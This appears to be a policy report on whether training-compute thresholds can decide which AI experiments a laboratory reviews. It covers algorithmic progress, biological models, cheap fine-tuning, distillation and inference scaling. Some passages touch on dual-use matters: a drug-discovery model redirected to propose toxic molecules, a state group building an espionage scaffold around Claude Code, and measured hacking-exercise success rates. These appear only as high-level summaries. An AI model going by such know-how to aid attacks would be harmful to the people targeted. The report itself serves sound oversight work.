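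The laboratory would have to estimate G before the run from small tests, which may understate it because some gains grow with scale. As a compromise, the laboratory could estimate a single G for the whole company once a year and use it to revise the cut-offs, while researchers report plain FLOP. The figures for individual experiments would be somewhat inaccurate, but nobody would have to argue about G for each one.

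### Do the largest runs still get there first?

Better training methods help large runs as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given ability becomes cheaper, so more people can produce it. For example, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because of both better methods and cheaper chips. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a more capable model. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

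The argument also applies well to a single laboratory. Its largest general-purpose run will normally show a new danger before its smaller runs can, which gives the staff time to prepare. If the compute required for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a run with a tenth of the compute could match the largest run after about 15 months, or after about nine months if it falls 20-fold a year. During that time, the laboratory can test what the large model can do and decide how much compute would make a smaller run worrying.

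This works only if the tests find the danger, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may overlook it until after release. The lead can also disappear in fields where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute improves them almost not at all and small developers catch up. A lead also doesn't remove older dangers. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can break into a company's network, an equally capable model later trained with 10²³ FLOP is just as dangerous, unless the company has improved its defences in the meantime.

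### Moving a threshold down, or up

Lowering a compute threshold as training methods improve would keep it at roughly the same level of capability. But Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. People may get better at defending themselves, which would make a model of a given capability less risky. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold are harmless. Better methods and cheaper chips bring more small developers within reach of any fixed threshold, and regulators may want to avoid burdening them. Cheaper chips alone do not change what a given amount of compute can produce, so raising a threshold because chips are cheaper means accepting more risk.

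Governments seem more likely to raise their thresholds than to lower them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) criticises the European Union for keeping a static threshold while the largest training runs keep growing. He reports that Erben and colleagues want the threshold raised to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewed periodically. Heim and Koessler discuss a threshold that automatically follows the largest existing model, and Hooker would tie it to a percentile of the models released each year.

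A threshold set as a fraction of a laboratory's largest run catches the newest models but soon misses known dangers. Suppose a laboratory's largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and it fully reviews every run above a tenth of that, or 10²⁵. If its largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP will by then take 2.8 × 10²³, nearly 600 times less than the threshold.

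Lowering the cut-off creates more work for the panel. Keeping up with two years of sixfold annual progress would mean dividing the cut-off by 36. If the laboratory spends its budget evenly across runs of different sizes, the panel would then have about 36 times as many runs to read, and no company will hire reviewers that quickly.

Each year the laboratory could run capability evaluations on a few models trained with slightly less compute than the cut-off. If they prove harmless even after a serious attempt to bring out dangerous abilities, the cut-off can stay where it is or go up. If one of them can do something that worried the panel in a larger model, the cut-off has to come down, even if that gives the panel more work. This is much more work than applying a yearly factor, but the laboratory would be relying on tests of its own models instead of choosing between published estimates of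 3 and 60.

### Biological and chemical models

Biological models vary widely in how much compute they take to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the version of AlphaFold published in 2020, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than half the compute of one standard Hugging Face design test, and about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. They expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but note that such specialised tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons.

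More recent models are much larger. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the US order's biological threshold by a factor of six. The largest version of ESM3, which generates proteins, took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to its developers. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula.

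| Model | What it works on | Training compute (FLOP) | Tier under the illustrative rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, 2020 version | Shapes of proteins | 10²⁰ | Log |
| xTrimoPGLM | Protein sequences | 6 × 10²³ | Full review |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein sequences, shapes and functions | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Full review |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Full review |

The illustrative rule would therefore catch the biggest biological models without any special provision. It would not catch small ones, and a 2022 study shows why that is a problem. As a security exercise, Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company took a model built to find medicines and made it search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. Even a server with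 eight A100 chips running at full speed for six hours performs only about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the laboratory counted all of that as training, the experiment would still need only a line in the log.

The study shows that a company can turn a harmless model into a worrying one without changing its compute enough for a reviewer to notice. It does not show that the model could have caused a disaster by itself. The toxicity ratings were predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules. Anyone who wanted to use the list would have had to know which molecules were plausible, obtain the ingredients, and make the molecules without being caught or killed.

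Compute may also be a poor guide to which of two biological models is riskier. Heim and Koessler say that for narrow tools such as AlphaFold, the evidence for scaling laws is thin and data quality matters much more than it does for general-purpose models. They say compute thresholds could make sense for language models trained on biological sequences, but that the evidence is similarly scarce. Hooker adds that the models close to or above the US threshold do not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones.

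Two recent schemes assess the risk of biological models mainly on criteria other than compute. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on getting language models to refuse dangerous biological requests, describes the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The index rates tools by their capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, assigns risk tiers by what a model can do, who can get access to it, and how serious the consequences could be for the biological function involved. It rates data analysis and the screening of compound libraries as low risk, and stresses that the same capability can serve ordinary medical research or a serious misuse.

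### A lower threshold or a question about the subject?

A laboratory could set lower compute cut-offs for biology. If it divided the illustrative cut-offs by a hundred, because biological tools use less compute, a run like AlphaFold's would get a short review instead of only a log entry. The rule would stay simple, and researchers could still apply it before a run. But the full panel would have to review any protein model above 10²¹ FLOP, however harmless its purpose, while a dangerous chemical model of 10¹⁸ FLOP could still go unreviewed.

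A lower compute threshold for biological models would need a definition of a biological model. Hooker mentions Galactica-120B, which Meta trained mostly on scientific text, and a Llama model fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. Both can work with biological sequences, but neither was trained primarily on them, so the US order's lower threshold would probably not have applied to either.

A laboratory could avoid most of this problem by asking, on the form for every experiment, whether the model will learn from or produce biological sequences or chemical structures. If so, a specialist would review the plan, regardless of how much compute it uses. In a laboratory that mainly builds general-purpose models, few experiments would qualify, and the specialist could dismiss most of them in minutes. A company that works only on biology would also have to sort experiments by what the model does.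 A program that screens existing compounds could go straight to the log, while one that designs new toxins or viruses would need the panel's review. This approach relies on researchers to classify their own work, so somebody should occasionally check a sample of the training data.

A specialist can also suggest precautions that fit the subject. The Evo 2 team, for instance, removed data on viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants before training. A FLOP count could have shown that the run was large, but not which data to remove.

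The strongest argument for leaving small specialised models alone is that only experts can use them. A chatbot explains things in plain language, whereas a protein model returns a sequence or a shape that most people can't interpret, and turning it into a physical substance takes laboratory skill. *BioTIER* notes a gap between how well language models do on biology tests and how much they improve people's laboratory work, although the studies suggest that they could help somewhat. The need for expertise is a good reason to worry less about a thief with no training, but it is less reassuring about a state weapons programme, which has its own biologists, or about a laboratory's own staff.

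The need for expertise may also fall as language models learn to operate the specialised tools. The same paper cites ABLE, a benchmark of how well language models use protein-design software. If a general-purpose model can choose the tool, run it and explain the output, its user needs to know less. A reviewer should therefore ask which people and which other models will have access to a small biological model.

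## How much can post-training add for little compute?

A fine-tune can produce a capable model with very little compute because it starts from a base model whose abilities come from an earlier and much larger run. In one well-known experiment, fine-tuning with a few millionths of the base model's compute nearly doubled its score on a difficult test. When the same researchers used different examples and about the same compute, the score did not improve, so a reviewer who looked only at the fine-tunes' own compute could not tell the two runs apart.

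### Seven chip-hours of training

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a language model reason at length before it answers. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, over half of them math problems, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They then cut the collection to 1,000 examples, mainly by discarding questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve and choosing from the rest for variety and long reasoning.

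Training on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, the experiment's own compute was:

16 chips × 1,560 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of the fine-tune at a few tens of dollars. A standard Hugging Face design test uses 27 times as much compute as the fine-tune. Alibaba had trained the 32-billion-parameter base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. The fine-tune added 0.0003 per cent to that.

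Before the fine-tune, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Afterwards it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it think for longer. A difference of one or two problems means little on such a small test, but the model also improved on 500 easier mathematical problems, from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent. Its score on 198 doctoral-level science questions rose from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent without the extra thinking.

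The choice of examples mattered far more than the amount of training. The model solved 15 AIME problems after training on the team's own selection of 1,000 examples, 11 when the 1,000 were picked at random, and 8, no more than the base model, when they were picked for variety alone. Using the better examples took almost no extra training compute. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours instead of seven, 56 times as much compute, and the resulting model solved 16 problems.

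### What the base model contributes

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pre-training, and that their fine-tuning only activated the ability. Their training data fit this explanation, since the model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from 1,000 answers of which only 54 per cent were correct by the team's automatic grading.

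Reinforcement learning shows more clearly why the base model matters. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. Each answer earns a reward r, which depends on whether it is right and follows the required format. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

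A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. The program adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question about how to get it right.

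The method therefore works only on problems that the base model sometimes solves. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. R1-Zero began with an average of 15.6 per cent on AIME 2024, and a problem solved at that rate has a 93 per cent chance of at least one right answer. For a weak model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16 per cent, and nearly all the training would be wasted. Two reinforcement learning runs that use the same amount of compute can thus have very different results, depending on how much compute went into their base models.

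### R1-Zero and o1

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's average on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The training took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or about 101,000 chip-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000. The H800 has the same rated speed as the H100 for this kind of arithmetic, so at 40 per cent utilisation the run used 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The base model has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 4 per cent to the compute used to train the base model.

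The true share may be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text. Epoch AI estimates the share at a fifth, but that would have required the chips to run at nearly full speed in a faster, 8-bit number format. Under the illustrative rule, the run would need full review if the chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation, but only a short review at 25 per cent. The laboratory could not have worked this out precisely beforehand, because the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training.

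Competition mathematics is harmless, but Guo and colleagues expect the method to work on any task that a program can reliably check. Breaking into a test computer is such a task, because the attempt either succeeds or fails. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that better reasoning can make a model's dangerous plans more practical.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, probably gained as much from a similarly small amount of training. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on the doctoral-level science questions and 50 per cent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 at its high setting scored 77 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but OpenAI has not published the figure, and Epoch AI is not certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. Some of the improvement comes from o1 reasoning for longer when it answers.

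Epoch AI adds that using the same compute for further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* accordingly treats o1 as an advance in method rather than in scale. A rough calculation supports the claim about pre-training. Mertens and colleagues found, on a different test, that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. At that rate, 10 per cent more compute would have raised GPT-4o's score from 48 per cent to a little under 49.

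### Earlier estimates of the gain

Researchers knew before the reasoning models that cheap additions could be worth a lot of pre-training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that developers apply after pre-training, including some that involve no further training. They expressed each benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

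compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A technique's gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute a model without the technique would have needed to perform equally well. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

Toolformer, one of their examples, is a model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same as for s1, and training the base model had taken 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, but showed no significant improvement at translation. The gain from teaching a model to follow instructions was even more uneven, exceeding 3,900 on instruction-following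 itself, with no gain on many other language tests.

These estimates come from other people's published results, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. Many are only lower bounds, because the comparison stops at the largest model tested. It is also unclear how far the gains add up when a developer combines several techniques. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why a reviewer should ask which ability an experiment is meant to improve, because a gain in arithmetic equivalent to using 20 times the training compute does not imply an equal gain in other abilities.

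### Distillation and the teacher's compute

A fine-tuned model can also gain ability from a second model. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, either the text it generates or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The s1 model was distilled from a Gemini model, and its best AIME score was 56.7 per cent, close to its teacher's 60.0 per cent.

DeepSeek used distillation on a larger scale, fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them problems that its reasoning model had worked through. At the average length that Guo and colleagues report, the examples contain 4.3 billion tokens. Training a model of 32 billion parameters on them two or three times takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1 per cent of the compute used to train the base model. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, not far behind the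 79.8 per cent of DeepSeek's finished reasoning model, R1.

Three amounts of compute contribute to a student: its own training, the teacher's generation of the examples, and the teacher's training. Epoch AI objects that current rules typically count only the first, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Suppose the illustrative 30-billion-parameter model writes 45 billion tokens, and a laboratory uses them to train a new model with one billion parameters. The choice of what to count then decides the tier:

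| What the laboratory counts | Compute (FLOP) | Tier under the illustrative rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student's training | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | Log |
| The same, plus generating the text | 3.0 × 10²¹ | Short review |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 1.1 × 10²³ | Full review |

A compute estimate that leaves out the teacher's training can understate what a student model will be able to do. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. But DistilBERT had 60 per cent of its teacher's parameters, and a much smaller student may keep far less of the performance.

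Counting the teacher's training compute also has no natural stopping point. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though nobody had put them there on purpose. If every model that contributes text adds its whole training compute, almost any model trained on recent web pages will get an enormous total. When the teacher belongs to another company, as Gemini did for s1, the laboratory may not know how much compute the teacher's training used.

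A laboratory could sensibly count the operations used to generate the examples, as the European Union does, and record the teacher's name separately. If the teacher has passed a capability evaluation, that gives the reviewer a better idea of what the student might learn than the student's FLOP total does. If not, the reviewer at least knows which model to test.

### When post-training is no longer small

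Post-training took little compute in these experiments partly because developers had only begun to expand it. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, compared with the tens of millions that leading laboratories often spend on pre-training one model. DeepSeek itself reports a lower figure of $294,000, which covers R1-Zero, R1 and the preparation of their training data.

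The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that reasoning training typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had by then used more than 10²⁶ in total. The compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, a developer who began with 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²⁶ in six to ten months. Growth would then have to slow, because reasoning training would already need as many chips as the largest existing runs.

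When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's reinforcement learning as at the scale of pre-training. This could mean chip time or FLOP, which may differ greatly. If chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed in pre-training and at 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning performs a quarter as many operations in the same chip time. By August 2026, OpenAI was planning reinforcement learning runs large enough to need safety decisions of their own.

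GPT-5 was probably the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. If pre-training compute had kept growing roughly a hundredfold between versions, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

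GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, which weakens the argument that a laboratory's largest run will show new dangers first. Staff who tested only GPT-4.5 could have missed abilities that appeared in GPT-5. A fixed compute threshold would still have covered both models, since each was far above any threshold a laboratory is likely to choose. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably reverse the fall in compute.

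Reinforcement learning may yield less per unit of compute as it grows. The model gets little feedback for the compute it uses, because it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single verdict. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers, so each verdict took about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In pre-training, the same base model got a correction on every token for about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, some 120,000 times less. A verdict on a whole solution can be worth much more than a correction to one token, as R1-Zero's scores suggest. But the early gains also took little compute because the starting amounts were so small. A developer could increase those amounts tenfold or a hundredfold before total compute doubled. Once reinforcement learning takes half the compute, another tenfold increase raises the total more than fivefold.

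The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues are evidence against reinforcement learning becoming less efficient, because the best share of compute for it rose with the budget. However, those models were tiny, and success in chess is unusually easy to judge. If reinforcement learning does become less efficient, a laboratory will need large runs to get further large gains from it, and own compute will register those runs but still miss small ones like s1.

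### Which operations to count

Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training compute, whereas the European Union and California also count later stages. One of Heim and Koessler's reasons was that fine-tuning adds very little to the total. That was true in 2024, but it is not true of a model whose reinforcement learning uses as much compute as its pre-training. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that post-training can improve a model greatly, and cite gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute. They propose allowing for these gains when setting the threshold, and testing models only after enhancing them as far as possible. They would repeat the tests periodically and whenever changes amount to a new family of models.

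If a rule's tiers are wide, counting reinforcement learning compute makes little difference to which tier a finished model falls in. Counting it adds about 4 per cent to R1-Zero's total. Even when reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, the total only doubles.

Epoch AI makes the more serious objection that a plain sum treats all operations as equally useful. If reasoning training keeps producing more capability per operation than pre-training, a future model could stay well below a compute threshold and still be more capable than the models the threshold was meant to cover. Most counting rules also leave out reward models, the separate models that developers train to score answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI recommends research into better measures and more use of evaluations, but its own published estimates of training compute still use the plain sum.

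The obvious repair is to give post-training a greater weight:

weighted compute = pre-training compute + w × post-training compute

However, no single value of the weight w would work. If the regression by Mertens and colleagues also held for the doctoral-level science questions, o1's gain would be equivalent to multiplying GPT-4o's training compute by about 43. If reasoning training used 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training, w would have to be about 420. The gain from s1 was equivalent to multiplying the base model's compute by only about 2.4, but it took so few operations that w would have to be about 500,000. For the 1,000 examples that Muennighoff's team chose only for variety, w would be zero on AIME. These calculations are crude, but better data could hardly make such different weights agree.

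### Own or cumulative compute?

A laboratory still has to choose which count decides the tier of an experiment on an existing model. Under the illustrative rule, the four experiments for which both figures are available would go to these tiers:

| Experiment | Own compute (FLOP) | Base model's compute (FLOP) | Result | Tier by own compute | Tier by cumulative compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
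| Toolformer | 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²² | Beat a model with 20 times the compute on facts and mathematics | Log | Short review |
| s1 | 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent | Log | Full review |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 2 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024 | Short review | Full review |
| R1-Zero | 1.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent | Full review | Full review |

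Measured by its own compute, s1 falls in the lowest tier, along with experiments that produce nothing of interest. To give s1 a short review, the laboratory would have to lower the first cut-off a hundredfold, to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and would then also have to review every standard design test. Even then, the ten-million-token fine-tune of the 30-billion-parameter model would fall below the cut-off, although it could teach the model to break into computer networks.

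A rule based on cumulative compute would flag all four experiments, but the total is about the same, 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for s1, for the version that gained nothing on AIME, and for a fine-tune that makes the same model more polite. At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars would pay for about 70,000 runs the size of s1, and the rule would send every one to the panel.

A lower cut-off on an experiment's own compute for strong base models would reduce the number of reviews, but the laboratory could not set it low enough to catch every large gain, because some gains require no training. Davidson and colleagues found that putting a few solved examples in the prompt improved performance on one set of language tasks as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

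## Does compute spent at run time break the link?

People can get more from a model without training it further by putting solved examples in the prompt, letting it reason for longer, running it many times or giving it tools. The inference compute this uses is not counted in the training total, which weakens the link between training compute and capability. It does not break the link, because the gains usually level off and the most heavily trained models benefit too. Experiments that train nothing are a bigger problem for a review rule based on training compute, because their own training compute is zero whatever they do.

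### Getting more from a fixed model

Inference compute rises with the number of tokens, and the simplest way to use more of it is to let the model reason longer before it answers. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, but afterwards the length of the reasoning is a setting. A 1,000-token answer from the illustrative 30-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a 100,000-token answer takes a hundred times as much.

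The user can also run many attempts and keep the best. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts. But the user still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy when automatic tests can check the answer, as with a computer program, but hard for an essay. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) looked at results from AlphaCode, a model that solves programming problems. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its candidate programs, generating more candidates eventually stopped helping, because the filter that chose the ten did not always pick the best ones.

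Search at run time can make a program much stronger without more training compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the final network of the Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves directly, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 when a search procedure consulted it thousands of times per move. By the Elo formula, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

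A model can also use tools through a scaffold, which is ordinary software that passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or command line and returns the results. A scaffold can also run several copies of the model as agents that divide up a task and check each other's work. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes an existing model far better at programming.

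### The exchange rate between inference and training

Ord concludes from the work of Villalobos and Atkinson that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. At that rate, a hundred times more inference compute is like moving a model up by half a tier to a full tier under the illustrative rule. Ord adds that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

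Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The calculation behind such an example is:

equivalent training compute = C × Rᵃ

If a model is trained with C FLOP and its inference compute increases by a factor of R, it would match a model trained with C × Rᵃ FLOP, where a is the exchange rate between inference and training compute. If ten times more inference is worth about 3 times more training, a is 0.5, and if it is worth 10 times more, a is 1. For C = 10²⁴ and R = 10,000, the model would match one trained with between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP. Ord's figure of 10²⁷ corresponds to a = 0.75.

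The example assumes that each of four successive tenfold increases helps as much as the one before. It also compares a small model that has an enormous inference budget with a large model that has an ordinary one, although the owner of the large model could raise its budget too. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the gains to last that long only for certain tasks:

| Kind of task | Useful increase in inference compute | Training compute it can replace | Largest training run that a 10²⁴-FLOP model could match |
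| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 10- to 100-fold | About 10-fold | About 10²⁵ |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100- to 1,000-fold | About 100-fold | About 10²⁶ |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |

By these figures, only tasks whose results are easy to check allow a jump to 10²⁷ FLOP, and even they would need at least 100,000 times more inference compute rather than 10,000. Villalobos and Atkinson observed such large gains only in programming and formal mathematics. They also had little confidence in the largest figures, which came from extending a trend over twice the range of their data. But they mention hacking, where a reviewer would least want a thousandfold jump, as a task whose results might be easy to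 check.

Their estimates predate reasoning models, which can use much more inference compute. Ord notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. He also points out that nobody has to pay for that much compute on every question. A company could not serve millions of users that way, but somebody who wants help with one attack might need only a few very expensive answers.

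### Inference, systems and assets

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that rules about models become less effective as more progress comes from outside the model. It distinguishes three kinds of gain. Inference gain comes from more compute at run time. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, so a small part of it uses training compute. Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developers and testers lacked, such as classified data or special equipment.

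Goemans and colleagues' most striking example of inference gain is an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini at its high setting. It used recursive self-aggregation, in which a model writes a set of solutions, combines groups of them into better ones, and repeats the process. This is good evidence that a small model can match a larger one by using more compute at run time. It is weaker evidence against compute thresholds because, as with Hooker's comparisons, the models may have differed much less in training compute than in size. Goemans and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Such a modest increase was probably enough only because the two models were already close in ability.

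One cited example of systems gain is Google's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for espionage. Building a good scaffold takes skill, but anyone who learns the design can copy it for free.

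Asset gain is the hardest of these to measure, because few people have the assets. In a laboratory, these might be unreleased code or a list of known weaknesses in the company's own systems. Giving a model that list takes almost no compute, but it could make an experiment on computer security much more dangerous.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that base models still limit what these additions can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known agents used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best results still come from frontier models. This argument is stronger for governments than for a laboratory, which controls who uses its unreleased models but still has to know what those models can do.

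### How success rises with the token budget

The best recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking exercise. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed those successes. The average attempt cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

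AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best current models on hacking exercises rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work, so a low budget rules out the hardest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

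Extra tokens help much less in some fields than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside computer security, with far larger budgets than most published tests allow. When an attempt grew too long for the model to handle, a program replaced the earlier text with a summary. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the program had saved it.

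| Test | What it covers | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
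| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25 per cent. Gains beyond the usual budget are small because testers usually allow several million tokens already. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models stopped improving within the usual budget, even though it is small. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack.

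These figures are generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. They are also rough, because the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the models were told whether they were right and 9 when they were not. Someone breaking into a computer gets this feedback from the attempt itself, since a stolen password either works or fails, although each failure may alert the defenders.

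### Do heavily trained models stay ahead?

Inference compute would weaken a rule based on training compute most if it let lightly trained models overtake heavily trained ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that this does not usually happen. Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models used, then averaged the best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget, and the gains from extra tokens levelled off in every period he examined. He wrote the paper on a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed treaty depends on training thresholds, but the paper does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

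Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold difference, but Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate is about 25 times more inference for ten times more training compute (1.4 orders of magnitude for one). At either rate, 10,000 times more inference would bring a 10²⁴-FLOP model near Ord's 10²⁷. His evidence against Ord's example is therefore that the gains from extra inference stop too soon, rather than that they are too small.

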